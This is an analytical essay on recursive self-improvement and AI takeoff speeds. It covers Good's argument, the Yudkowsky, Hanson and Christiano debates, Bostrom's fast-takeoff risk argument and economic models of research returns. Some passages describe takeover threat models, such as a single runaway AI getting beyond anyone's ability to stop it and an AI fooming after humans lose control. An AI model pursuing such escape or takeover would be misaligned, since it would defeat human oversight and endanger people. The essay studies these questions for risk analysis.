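# The dispute over recursive self-improvement: whether skeptics of AI takeoff give it too little weight

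## What is recursive self-improvement, and what do the two sides disagree about?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which are then better at producing their successors. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that this process would raise AI capabilities at an accelerating rate. Such an explosion would drive takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take months or less, while a slow one would take years or decades.

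Skeptics doubt that recursive self-improvement will cause a fast takeoff, or that it matters much for AI risk, though many accept that AI already helps with AI research. Proponents think it could plausibly cause a fast takeoff and should be central to thinking about AI risk. They don't necessarily want a fast takeoff, and some dread it. The dispute is hard to follow partly because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean quite different things.

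### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) set out the argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Suppose that people build a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the machine can design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected such machines to design all the later ones. In a passage reproduced by the quotation archive organism.earth, he called it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does not depend on the date.

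The last step of Good's argument is its weak point. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out what Good left implicit, that the design process repeats, with each system building a successor that is better at AI research than itself. Even then, the improvements may still shrink. Suppose a machine builds a successor 10% better than itself, that successor builds one 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is a better designer than the one before it, as Good supposed, but the improvement levels off about 21% above the starting point. The outcome would be very different if the gains held their size, grew, or came at ever shorter intervals.

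In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" because in their models an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop hits a bottleneck. A bottleneck is an input, such as computing power or data, whose scarcity limits progress however much research labour is available. A defender of Good could answer that a machine so far beyond people would get around such obstacles. That may be right, but it needs a further premise that is not in Good's three steps, namely that researchers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of their problems.

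### How companies build a frontier model

Good pictured one machine designing the next. Later writers pictured a "seed AI", a small program that understands and rewrites its own source code. Neither is much like the way companies now make AI.

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, is a neural network that gains its abilities through training. Software adjusts the network's weights, an enormous collection of internal numbers, until the network does well on large amounts of text and on practice tasks. People do a good deal of work around that step. Someone has an idea, such as changing the network's layout or the mix of training data. Engineers write the code and try the idea on small models first, because a full training run costs too much to risk on an untested idea. Others gather and filter data, or generate it with existing models. Staff then start the large run,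 which is spread over many machines, and watch for signs of failure. Afterwards they evaluate the model, testing what it can do and how it behaves, and choose which ideas to carry into the next one. Training and experiments use compute, the computing power that also runs the finished models.

AI already contributes to most of this work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tries to estimate how much. It divides the work into six categories (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing, communicating) and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

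OpenAI then applied the same scheme to its researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that use rose in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated at the start of the year, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs have grown noticeably since. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. That share may understate their role in planning, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, but OpenAI also states that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

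Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, draws much the same line between engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic's model Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that by August, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and performed none of it fully autonomously.

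AI systems can even help choose which ideas to pursue. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. Chan and colleagues treat automation as a matter of degree, from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything.

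### One term, several meanings

Because automation is this uneven, whether RSI has begun depends on the definition. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorted some prominent users of the term by what they mean by it. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Favaro and Clark require an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. RSI began years ago under the loosest of these definitions but has not happened under the strictest.

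Individual authors also use the term in more than one sense. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) records that Clark, in the same month as the Anthropic essay, distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous design of a successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding rise in the productivity of AI companies. An online post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, draws a different distinction. In the "easy" sense, AIs replace human AI researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the "hard" sense, a system rebuilds itself while keeping its memories and goals, which is close to the old idea of seed AI.

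The word "slow" can also mislead. In the definition that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, which Cunningham's survey also quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy takes about fifteen years to double, so someone who predicts a slow takeoff in this sense is still predicting an upheaval.

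The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, writing on the economist Noah Smith's blog in September 2026, sorted the possibilities into five types. Type 1 is a gain in the productivity of human researchers. Types 2 to 4 cover growing autonomy under diminishing returns, where each improvement takes more effort than the last. Type 5 is a runaway loop to superintelligence, which would require increasing returns. Naam sees real progress on Type 1 and on Type 2, where powerful models train and improve smaller ones. He finds no clear evidence yet for Type 3, despite some strong claims from the Chinese company Alibaba, and certainly none for Type 4. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously one day, but doubts that this will lead to Type 5 without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak even to sustain itself.

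Naam's scale covers the range of possibilities well, but it combines two things that can vary separately. Types 1 to 4 differ in who does the work, and Type 5 differs from Type 4 in how much the work yields. Epoch AI points out that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, start well before AI research is fully automatic, because AI would already be giving researchers substantial help. A self-improvement loop that speeds up while people still choose the direction has no obvious place among the five types.

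Cunningham and colleagues avoid the difficulty by not using "RSI" as a technical term. They refer instead to feedback loops, which most technologies have, and to automatability, which AI reaches when it can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a far stricter sense than the usual one.

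### Four claims that travel together

Behind the competing definitions stand four claims, and an argument about RSI may concern any of them:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. AI can take over that research completely.
3. Once it does, the loop accelerates.
4. The acceleration matters for the risks of AI.

Someone can accept that AI speeds up research without accepting the rest of the argument. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 commentary, reports Anthropic's gains in coding without disputing them but still calls the potential for RSI distant. Yang, a critic whose view Der Spiegel (2026) reports, also accepts that programmers now write much more code. But Yang thinks a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the remaining steps alone. Today, people choose which part of the code the AI should improve and then check the results.

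Skeptics often argue that the last few percent of the work to be automated will set the pace of AI research. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a process that is 95% automated, where the remaining 5% (taste, creativity, bureaucracy, anything that needs human time) can slow the whole process. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if AI could do all the research, companies might keep employing people for it because of regulation or slow adoption. Human staff at an AI company would therefore not prove that the research still requires them.

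Naam is the clearest example of someone who accepts eventual autonomy but rejects a runaway. His position is coherent, as the example of the shrinking gains shows, but it is hard to test by watching the speed of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the conditions under which small improvements grow or fade as they pass from one generation of AI to the next. In that model, a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. For example, a company might improve its models quickly just because it doubled its supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI will accelerate only in "narrow" abilities, the ones useful for optimising AI research, while broader, economically valuable abilities lag behind.

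Someone can accept that the loop accelerates and still question how much the acceleration matters. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* expects models to improve faster but rejects a "hard takeoff" in the wider economy this decade, because courts, regulators, power grids and factories will slow adoption. Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and unsure how much the debate matters in practice, because he expects ordinary progress to make the AI of 2040 look godlike even without one.

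People who agree that recursive self-improvement would matter can still disagree about whether its effects would be good or bad. Chan and colleagues describe both kinds. Faster research could lead to defences and better tools for overseeing AI sooner. It could also lead to dangerous capabilities sooner, produce errors that people find harder to notice, and leave institutions further behind, since they already take years to respond to a new technology.

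Much of the public dispute comes from people responding to different claims on this list. In *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer in Fortune, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says a kind of RSI has been going on for a while, since people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls RSI probably the worst idea in the history of humanity. These statements don't contradict each other, because Thickstun is describing AI that assists researchers, while Aguirre is warning against AI that replaces them.

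The slippage can also happen inside one argument. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) asks whether an explosion of RSI is coming in 2027. Its case for "yes" lists four things that would have to be true: AI writes better code every few months, it moves on to open-ended tasks, engineers hand over more work with no loss of quality, and experts come to rate its work above that of the best human coders. All four are about how well AI does the engineering. A skeptic like Naam could accept them all and still expect no explosion, because none is about whether the next improvement is harder to find than the last.

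### What "too little weight" could mean

Jack Clark made a mild version of the charge against skeptics in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) when he said that, "contrary to some popular opinion", AI progress will speed up in the coming years. In stronger versions, the charge is that skeptics miss the main source of danger. The charge can mean several things, and each would need different evidence to support it.

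The complaint that skeptics give recursive self-improvement too little weight may mean that they have never considered it. A forecast of AI's effects that extends the present rate of progress, and does not address whether AI might change that rate, would be open to this complaint. It does not apply to Naam, who has written a long essay on the subject.

The criticism may mean that skeptics have considered recursive self-improvement and put its probability too low. Showing this would require evidence about the self-improvement loop itself. A single outcome would be limited evidence, because a forecaster who gives something a 10% chance is not necessarily wrong if it happens. Naam acknowledges that he could be making this sort of mistake, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

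The charge may also mean that skeptics wrongly judge the matter irrelevant. It would apply most naturally to Smith, who doubts that the debate has practical importance. To prove him wrong, a proponent would have to show that speed itself matters, for example because a change that takes one year leaves less time to correct errors than the same change over fifteen. Skeptics could not answer this charge by saying that a runaway is improbable. Someone might reasonably put the chance at one in twenty and still be wrong to ignore it if the result could be a catastrophe.

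Proponents, in turn, may overestimate the chance of runaway self-improvement or treat it as the only route to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes several other routes, including harmful human use, failures within organisations and competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems. It notes that people can do severe harm with AI that has little autonomy.

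## How did self-improvement become central to the argument about AI risk?

The modern debate about self-improving AI began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which proposed building a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than people and repeatedly redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it overtook them. At the time, he saw this as a way to avoid a catastrophe. He thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He set 2010 as the target date and would have preferred 2005.

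Yudkowsky first expected that building a seed AI would take a whole open-source industry, because he considered a mind too complex for any single project. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000 to pursue this goal, he decided that a private research team might manage it. In January 2001, he told a mailing list that he had worked out how to build the seed AI himself on a cluster of networked computers (Yudkowsky 2001). At about the same time, the Institute announced on a Foresight Institute news page that its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level.

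Yudkowsky (2002) gave a more careful account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He wrote that human culture improves itself only weakly, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge but doesn't change the brains doing the learning. A seed AI would improve itself strongly, because each gain could also raise the intelligence of the system making the improvements.

He did not expect this to be fast at first. A barely intelligent program could improve only small parts of itself, and its programmers would do nearly all the important work. Later it might take over a significant share, while the programmers' creativity still drove progress. Later still it would make the same kinds of improvements as they did, but less well. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". The middle stage resembles OpenAI's 2026 description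 of its own research, in which agents write much of the code and people set the priorities.

Yudkowsky thought AI would have a natural advantage at programming. He compared human programmers to blind painters, since people have no sense organ for code. An AI that could perceive code directly might therefore beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. Later summaries, such as the LessWrong forum's entry *Seed AI*, tend to leave out the long role he gave human programmers.

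The plan also laid the basis for the argument about risk. If a small team could start a process that made a machine far more capable than anyone else, the outcome would depend heavily on the machine's initial goals. The Singularity Institute soon began studying how to make those goals benevolent. The president's letter in its *Strategic Plan* (2011) warned that machines better than people at designing AI could quickly lead to vastly more intelligent agents.

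### One machine or a whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the subject in a series of blog posts. The publisher of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* describes the question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom".

According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process that is good at improving other things should either stall or take off when someone turns it on itself. Steady progress at a human pace would be extraordinarily unlikely, because the gains from each improvement would have to be just large enough to keep the process going. He also pointed to evolution. Human brains differ from those of chimpanzees by a fairly modest amount of redesign, yet humans went to the moon. A modest improvement in the design of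 an AI might have similarly large effects.

Hanson read the same history differently. He thought humans had pulled ahead of chimpanzees because they could accumulate culture, which was a one-time gain. Most human ability now lies in an enormous stock of tools, skills and knowledge, spread over many people and firms. An AI project with one clever new idea would still need the rest of this stock and would have to trade with everyone else to get it. Growth might speed up a great deal, but the whole economy would share in it, and no single machine would get far ahead of everyone else.

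Hanson expected people to learn to copy human brains into software, which would transform the labour market. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen and how much of it one developer could keep. This matters for risk because a machine has much less opportunity to take over if thousands of competitors share its advances.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both relied heavily on analogies with evolution and economic history, since nobody in 2008 had an AI that could do AI research. When they debated again in person in 2011, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the very local outcome he pictured, in which a small team combines a few deep insights to produce a program smart enough to reprogram itself. Some economists found even Hanson's position too bold. A writer for Econlib (2013) agreed with him that any superintelligence would arrive gradually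 and in many places, but was surprised that he took the idea so seriously.

The debate did lead to a better question than whether AI is more like a brain or an economy, which nobody can measure. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves by applying its improved abilities to itself. People can at least try to measure those returns.

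### Chalmers and Bostrom

Meanwhile the argument had reached academic philosophy. In 2010 David Chalmers published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, which split Good's reasoning into steps so that critics could attack them one at a time. The steps are that people will build AI at about the human level, that this will lead to AI somewhat above that level, and that this in turn will lead to AI far above it.

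Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each later one, so his conclusion could be true even if takeoff is slow. The last step depends on the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least an equally large proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If the gains halve with every generation, the assumption fails. He also listed things that could interrupt the process, including disasters and a decision by people or machines not to continue.

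Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did the most to connect the speed of takeoff with danger. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. He described the rate of improvement as the skilled design effort going into the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Humans supply the effort at first, but at some point the system supplies most of it, and from then on every gain in its intelligence also increases the effort. Improvement then speeds up unless the resistance rises just as quickly.

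Bostrom considered a slow takeoff unlikely. He argued that in a fast one, the leading project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and the goals of a single machine might then determine the future. This made self-improvement central to the argument about risk. Many people already worried that a powerful AI might have the wrong goals. In a sudden takeoff, developers would have only one chance to get those goals right, with little warning and no rival system strong enough to intervene.

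### Christiano's slower takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano accepted that AI would become enormously powerful but argued that it would probably do so more gradually. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly capable AI could still transform the economy and warfare. Christiano therefore expected that by the time anyone built the system Bostrom feared, the world would already be full of systems nearly as good.

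This is the reasoning behind his growth-based definition of a slow takeoff. He expected AI to cause growth of, say, 50% a year some years before it could double world output in a single year. But he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The comparison with chimpanzees was also part of this argument. If a small change in brains made humans far more capable than chimpanzees, perhaps AI will cross a similar threshold and make slightly weaker predecessors irrelevant. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can. This is a good reply to the analogy, but it does not rule out thresholds, because a company can select hard for usefulness and still be surprised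 by what the next model can do. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in September 2021 without settling the matter.

In Christiano's version, AI disrupts the world earlier than in Yudkowsky's because the weaker systems matter too. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, has estimated the pace with an economic model. In the model, as described in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The essay compares this fast but continuous progress to skiing down Mount Everest.

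### Did deep learning make the idea obsolete?

Deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, caused two problems for the original picture of seed AI. First, people made AI systems far more capable by training bigger networks with more compute, so the systems did not need to improve themselves. Second, these networks were hard to rewrite. A seed AI was supposed to understand its own design, but even the makers of a trained network understand its weights poorly.

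In a written conversation in 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether the early focus on self-improvement had been a mistake. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had relied too much on an elegant abstraction and given too little weight to how messy things become in practice. Yudkowsky admitted a different mistake, saying that his argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. He had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest answer to Hanson, and had missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier and for a more boring reason, because companies could make rapid progress on a problem by using thousands of chips.

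Ngo replied that such an argument tacitly assumes that nothing else will come along and make the mechanism less relevant. If that assumption is false, the whole argument is wrong. Yudkowsky conceded this but maintained that a sufficiently smart AI would still foom if people lost control of it.

He also said that he had always presented self-improvement as a way for AI to go far beyond human level, never as the way to reach it. His 2002 paper mostly supports this, but his plan from 2000 contradicts it, because the seed AI in that plan starts out "dumber than human" and redesigns itself to human level and beyond.

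In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, defended the old focus in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They argued that critics had forgotten whom the argument was meant to persuade. Around 2008, many people thought that AI could never greatly exceed humans, or that growth would continue as usual if it did. Self-improvement was a simple way to show that they were wrong, since an AI as good as its designers could take over their work. Soares and Bensinger called this a "super conservative argument" and wrote that the game-playing system AlphaZero had vindicated it by surpassing human play even without general intelligence. They granted that seed AI had probably been Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, and that MIRI had been slow to see how far deep learning could go.

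A commenter objected that this made the early interest in seed AI sound like a debating strategy. Around 2006, the Institute said on its website that it was seeking funds for a long-term project to create recursively self-improving AI, which it called "a Singularity seed". In 2011 Yudkowsky still jokingly described the organisation as an institute for "Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

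The commenter is right about the history. The announcements from 2000 and 2001, years before the debate with Hanson, describe something the Institute meant to build. Soares and Bensinger are right that the conclusion does not depend on seed AI. If AI can exceed humans by a wide margin through training alone, the people who denied that it could were wrong, whatever the Institute was planning. But AlphaZero is weaker support than they suggest. It became superhuman by playing games against itself under fixed rules, with a clear result each time, and it did not design a better learning system. It supports their conclusion that machines can far surpass people, but is little evidence about whether self-improvement would make that happen. Ngo is also right that a forecaster who identifies one powerful mechanism still has to ask whether another will produce the same result first.

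In the comments, Christiano asked why anyone should expect AI to be so much better at AI research than at other work. He expected it to overtake people at both at roughly the same time, and to help with research in ordinary ways, such as writing code alongside human engineers. On that view, automated research still speeds up progress, but over years, and many firms share the benefits. Soares answered that he and Yudkowsky might have confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds. He said he expected sudden jumps mainly for reasons other than self-improvement, so refuting the seed AI story would not be enough to change his mind.

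### From a program to a company

Deep learning makes it hard for a model to rewrite its own weights, but AI can still do ordinary AI research much as people do, without understanding every weight. The newer argument for an intelligence explosion is based on this ability to do research.

Carl Shulman, who had contributed to the 2008 debate, explained the basic idea in an interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023). If an AI can replace a human worker, then with twice as many computers you can run two copies, which can work on different problems. Some copies can improve software and others can design or manufacture better hardware, which makes it possible to run more and better copies.

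Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized this idea in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that companies could run the equivalent of many millions of automated AI researchers, which might make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes such a speedup month by month at an invented company called OpenBrain. At one point the company runs 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any person, yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as before, because research also needs experiments, compute and good judgement. Later systems that are better at research speed up progress much more.

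This scenario draws on both sides of the older debate. Most of the progress happens inside one or two leading companies, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But they make that progress by automating ordinary research a piece at a time, which is much closer to what Christiano described, and they never have to find a single brilliant design. The loop is also bigger because it includes data centres, budgets and human managers, so outsiders have more to measure and possibly more chances to intervene.

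### Are skeptics still arguing against the old picture?

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) criticizes a view that he explicitly takes from Good, from Bostrom and from Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that self-improvement would reach superintelligence within weeks. He argues that intelligence alone cannot get around the time needed for experiments.

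In Luuk's model, an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test. An agent with intelligence β, a number from 0 to 1, picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)r, where r is the share of available hypotheses that are productive. If one in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the smarter agent is about 4.8 times as fast. However rare productive hypotheses become, its advantage can't exceed ninefold, the ratio of the two intelligence levels. Test speed matters even more. In his simulations, an agent that always picked a productive hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical world, and 9.4 when they were quick, as in digital work.

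This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks a clever machine could invent advanced nanotechnology over a weekend. It is less useful against Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo, because each simulated agent keeps the same β and so never gets better at research. Each agent also tests one hypothesis at a time instead of running thousands of copies. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital fields, and AI research is largely digital, although its experiments still take time and compute.

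*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) stays even closer to the idea of seed AI. It argues that fully autonomous self-improvement may require a system to hold an adequate description of its own workings, and it finds no evidence that current language models have one. That requirement may hold for a model that has to rebuild itself. A company of AI researchers needs much less, because human researchers have trained better networks for years without fully understanding the networks or their own brains. Some of the evidence the paper reviews does apply to such a company, however. Many existing self-improvement loops level off after a few rounds, and the more successful ones still rely on tests that people designed. The company could have the same problem if its AIs cannot tell which of their ideas are good.

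Other skeptics address the newer picture directly, with arguments that don't depend on whether a program can read its own source code. Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that AI gained a handful of major abilities in about ten years, while the compute behind it grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, or at least a billionfold. If new abilities depend on that kind of growth, a company full of artificial researchers may still have to wait for chips.

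Proponents can make the opposite mistake by dropping the seed AI scenario but keeping its timetable. Yudkowsky's "weeks or less" was a claim about a program that could rewrite itself almost at once. A company that has to train each new model and wait for its experiments to finish might still improve its AI alarmingly fast, but proponents need a separate argument for how fast.

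## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

The speed of a self-improvement loop depends on two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, but each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Economists have a simple model of these effects, and in its most basic form the outcome depends on a single number.

### The simplest model

The model assumes that A = R^r, where A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of compute, and R is all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The exponent r is the returns to research effort, or how many times A doubles for each doubling of R. Doubling R makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

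Now suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R grows at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before. But the AI also supplies effort twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

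If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Growth in a straight line |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Infinite after about 41 months |

At r = 1 the two effects cancel out. Below 1 the loop fades, though it never stops. At r = 0.5, for example, the software's efficiency rises by the same amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Above 1 the loop speeds up. At r = 2 each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. Most of the growth comes at the end, with the software 68 times as efficient as at the start after three years and about 1,800 times as efficient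 after 40 months.

No real process reaches infinity. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models thinks one would. AI would eventually reach a limit. There may be a best possible neural network for a given chip, or skills that no available training data can teach. The curve would then flatten into an S shape. Ord argues that such models may still fit well for a short period in which capabilities rise by many orders of magnitude. A model with r = 2 is therefore best read as predicting that progress speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

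The software engineer Steve Newman argues in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that a "foom" loop is far from inevitable even once AI is slightly better than people at designing AI, because each further improvement will probably take more effort than the last. In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, better software lets the same chips do more work, which allows more software research, which improves the software further. That loop can also fade or speed up. Newman thinks his and Davidson's opinions are mostly compatible, but he expects less from self-improvement.

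A loop that fades can still be very fast for a while. Take r = 0.5 again, and suppose the first doubling takes one month because the company starts with an enormous number of artificial researchers. The next doublings take two, four and eight months, so the software is 16 times as efficient after 15 months. If efficiency instead tripled every year, a common estimate of the recent pace, it would rise only about fourfold in that time and would not catch up with the fading loop until the fourth year. Newman could be right about the long run, and software could still make about two and a half years of progress, at the recent pace, in 15 months.

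*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats speed and self-amplification as separate questions. In its model, a group of organisations can be self-amplifying even if none of them is on its own, provided they share their improvements. An estimate for a single company could therefore miss a loop that runs through the industry.

### What is r for AI software?

Researchers estimate r from past data because no company has fully automated research yet. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates for some time, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

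Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They drew their figures for recent progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort. Headcount leaves out compute, so if researchers also made progress because they had more chips for experiments, this method will overestimate r.

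Cunningham and colleagues try to count both. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that total research effort triples every year. For efficiency, they use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, which means efficiency also triples. That puts r at about 1, the boundary between a loop that fades and one that speeds up.

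This is an unlucky place for an estimate to land, because small changes in the data change the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of software progress. If research effort triples each year, they imply quite different values of r:

- Hans Gundlach and colleagues put progress at 2.5-fold a year for pretraining, the long first stage of training, in the largest models. That gives an r of 0.83, and each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last.
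- Parker Whitfill and colleagues put it at 3.5-fold for the whole process of making a model. That gives 1.14, and each doubling would take about 8% less time.
- Ho's newer estimate, from 2026, is tenfold for the whole process. That gives 2.1, slightly more explosive than the r = 2 example above.

The figure for research effort is no more certain. To combine people and compute into one number, Cunningham and colleagues need to know how much companies spend on each, but they found no public data on how much compute is used to run AI that helps with research. The missing data used to matter little, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress isn't, r is lower than 1.

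Nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much extra compute should have improved a model, then credit the rest of the improvement to better software. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of these software gains help mainly in very large training runs. If so, an automated research team with a fixed supply of chips might find excellent new methods but benefit little from them. Cunningham and colleagues mention a more hopeful reading, in which researchers developed methods for large training runs because they expected more chips, and would otherwise have found different ones.

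According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson estimate that past discoveries alone don't make software progress accelerate, as do Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho in a 2024 survey of methods. This result doesn't support the skeptics, because it concerns a research staff of fixed size. In the simple model, progress with a fixed staff slows down for every value of r, including 2. Runaway growth requires the staff to grow as the software improves, which automation would make possible.

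Davidson's own forecasts show how uncertain any such estimate is. Newman reports that Davidson expects the step from 20% automation to full automation to take about three years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

### Measuring the loop before research is fully automatic

The simple model starts when AI has taken over all the research. At present people still do much of it, so a better model adds to research effort without replacing it. In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a model of this intermediate stage in a METR note, and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues sets it out in full. It divides the loop into three links:

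1. More research effort makes software more efficient. This is r again.
2. More efficient software produces more capable AI.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

Each link's strength is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three strengths. If that product is above 1, an improvement comes back around the loop larger than it started, and progress accelerates even if nobody adds staff or chips. If it is below 1, the improvement comes back smaller.

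Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the past, doubling the compute behind a model has raised its score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which works out to roughly 15% more effort per point.

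They compare this threshold with actual gains, using two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required about an elevenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and researchers' productivity is only one part of research effort, because experiments also need compute.

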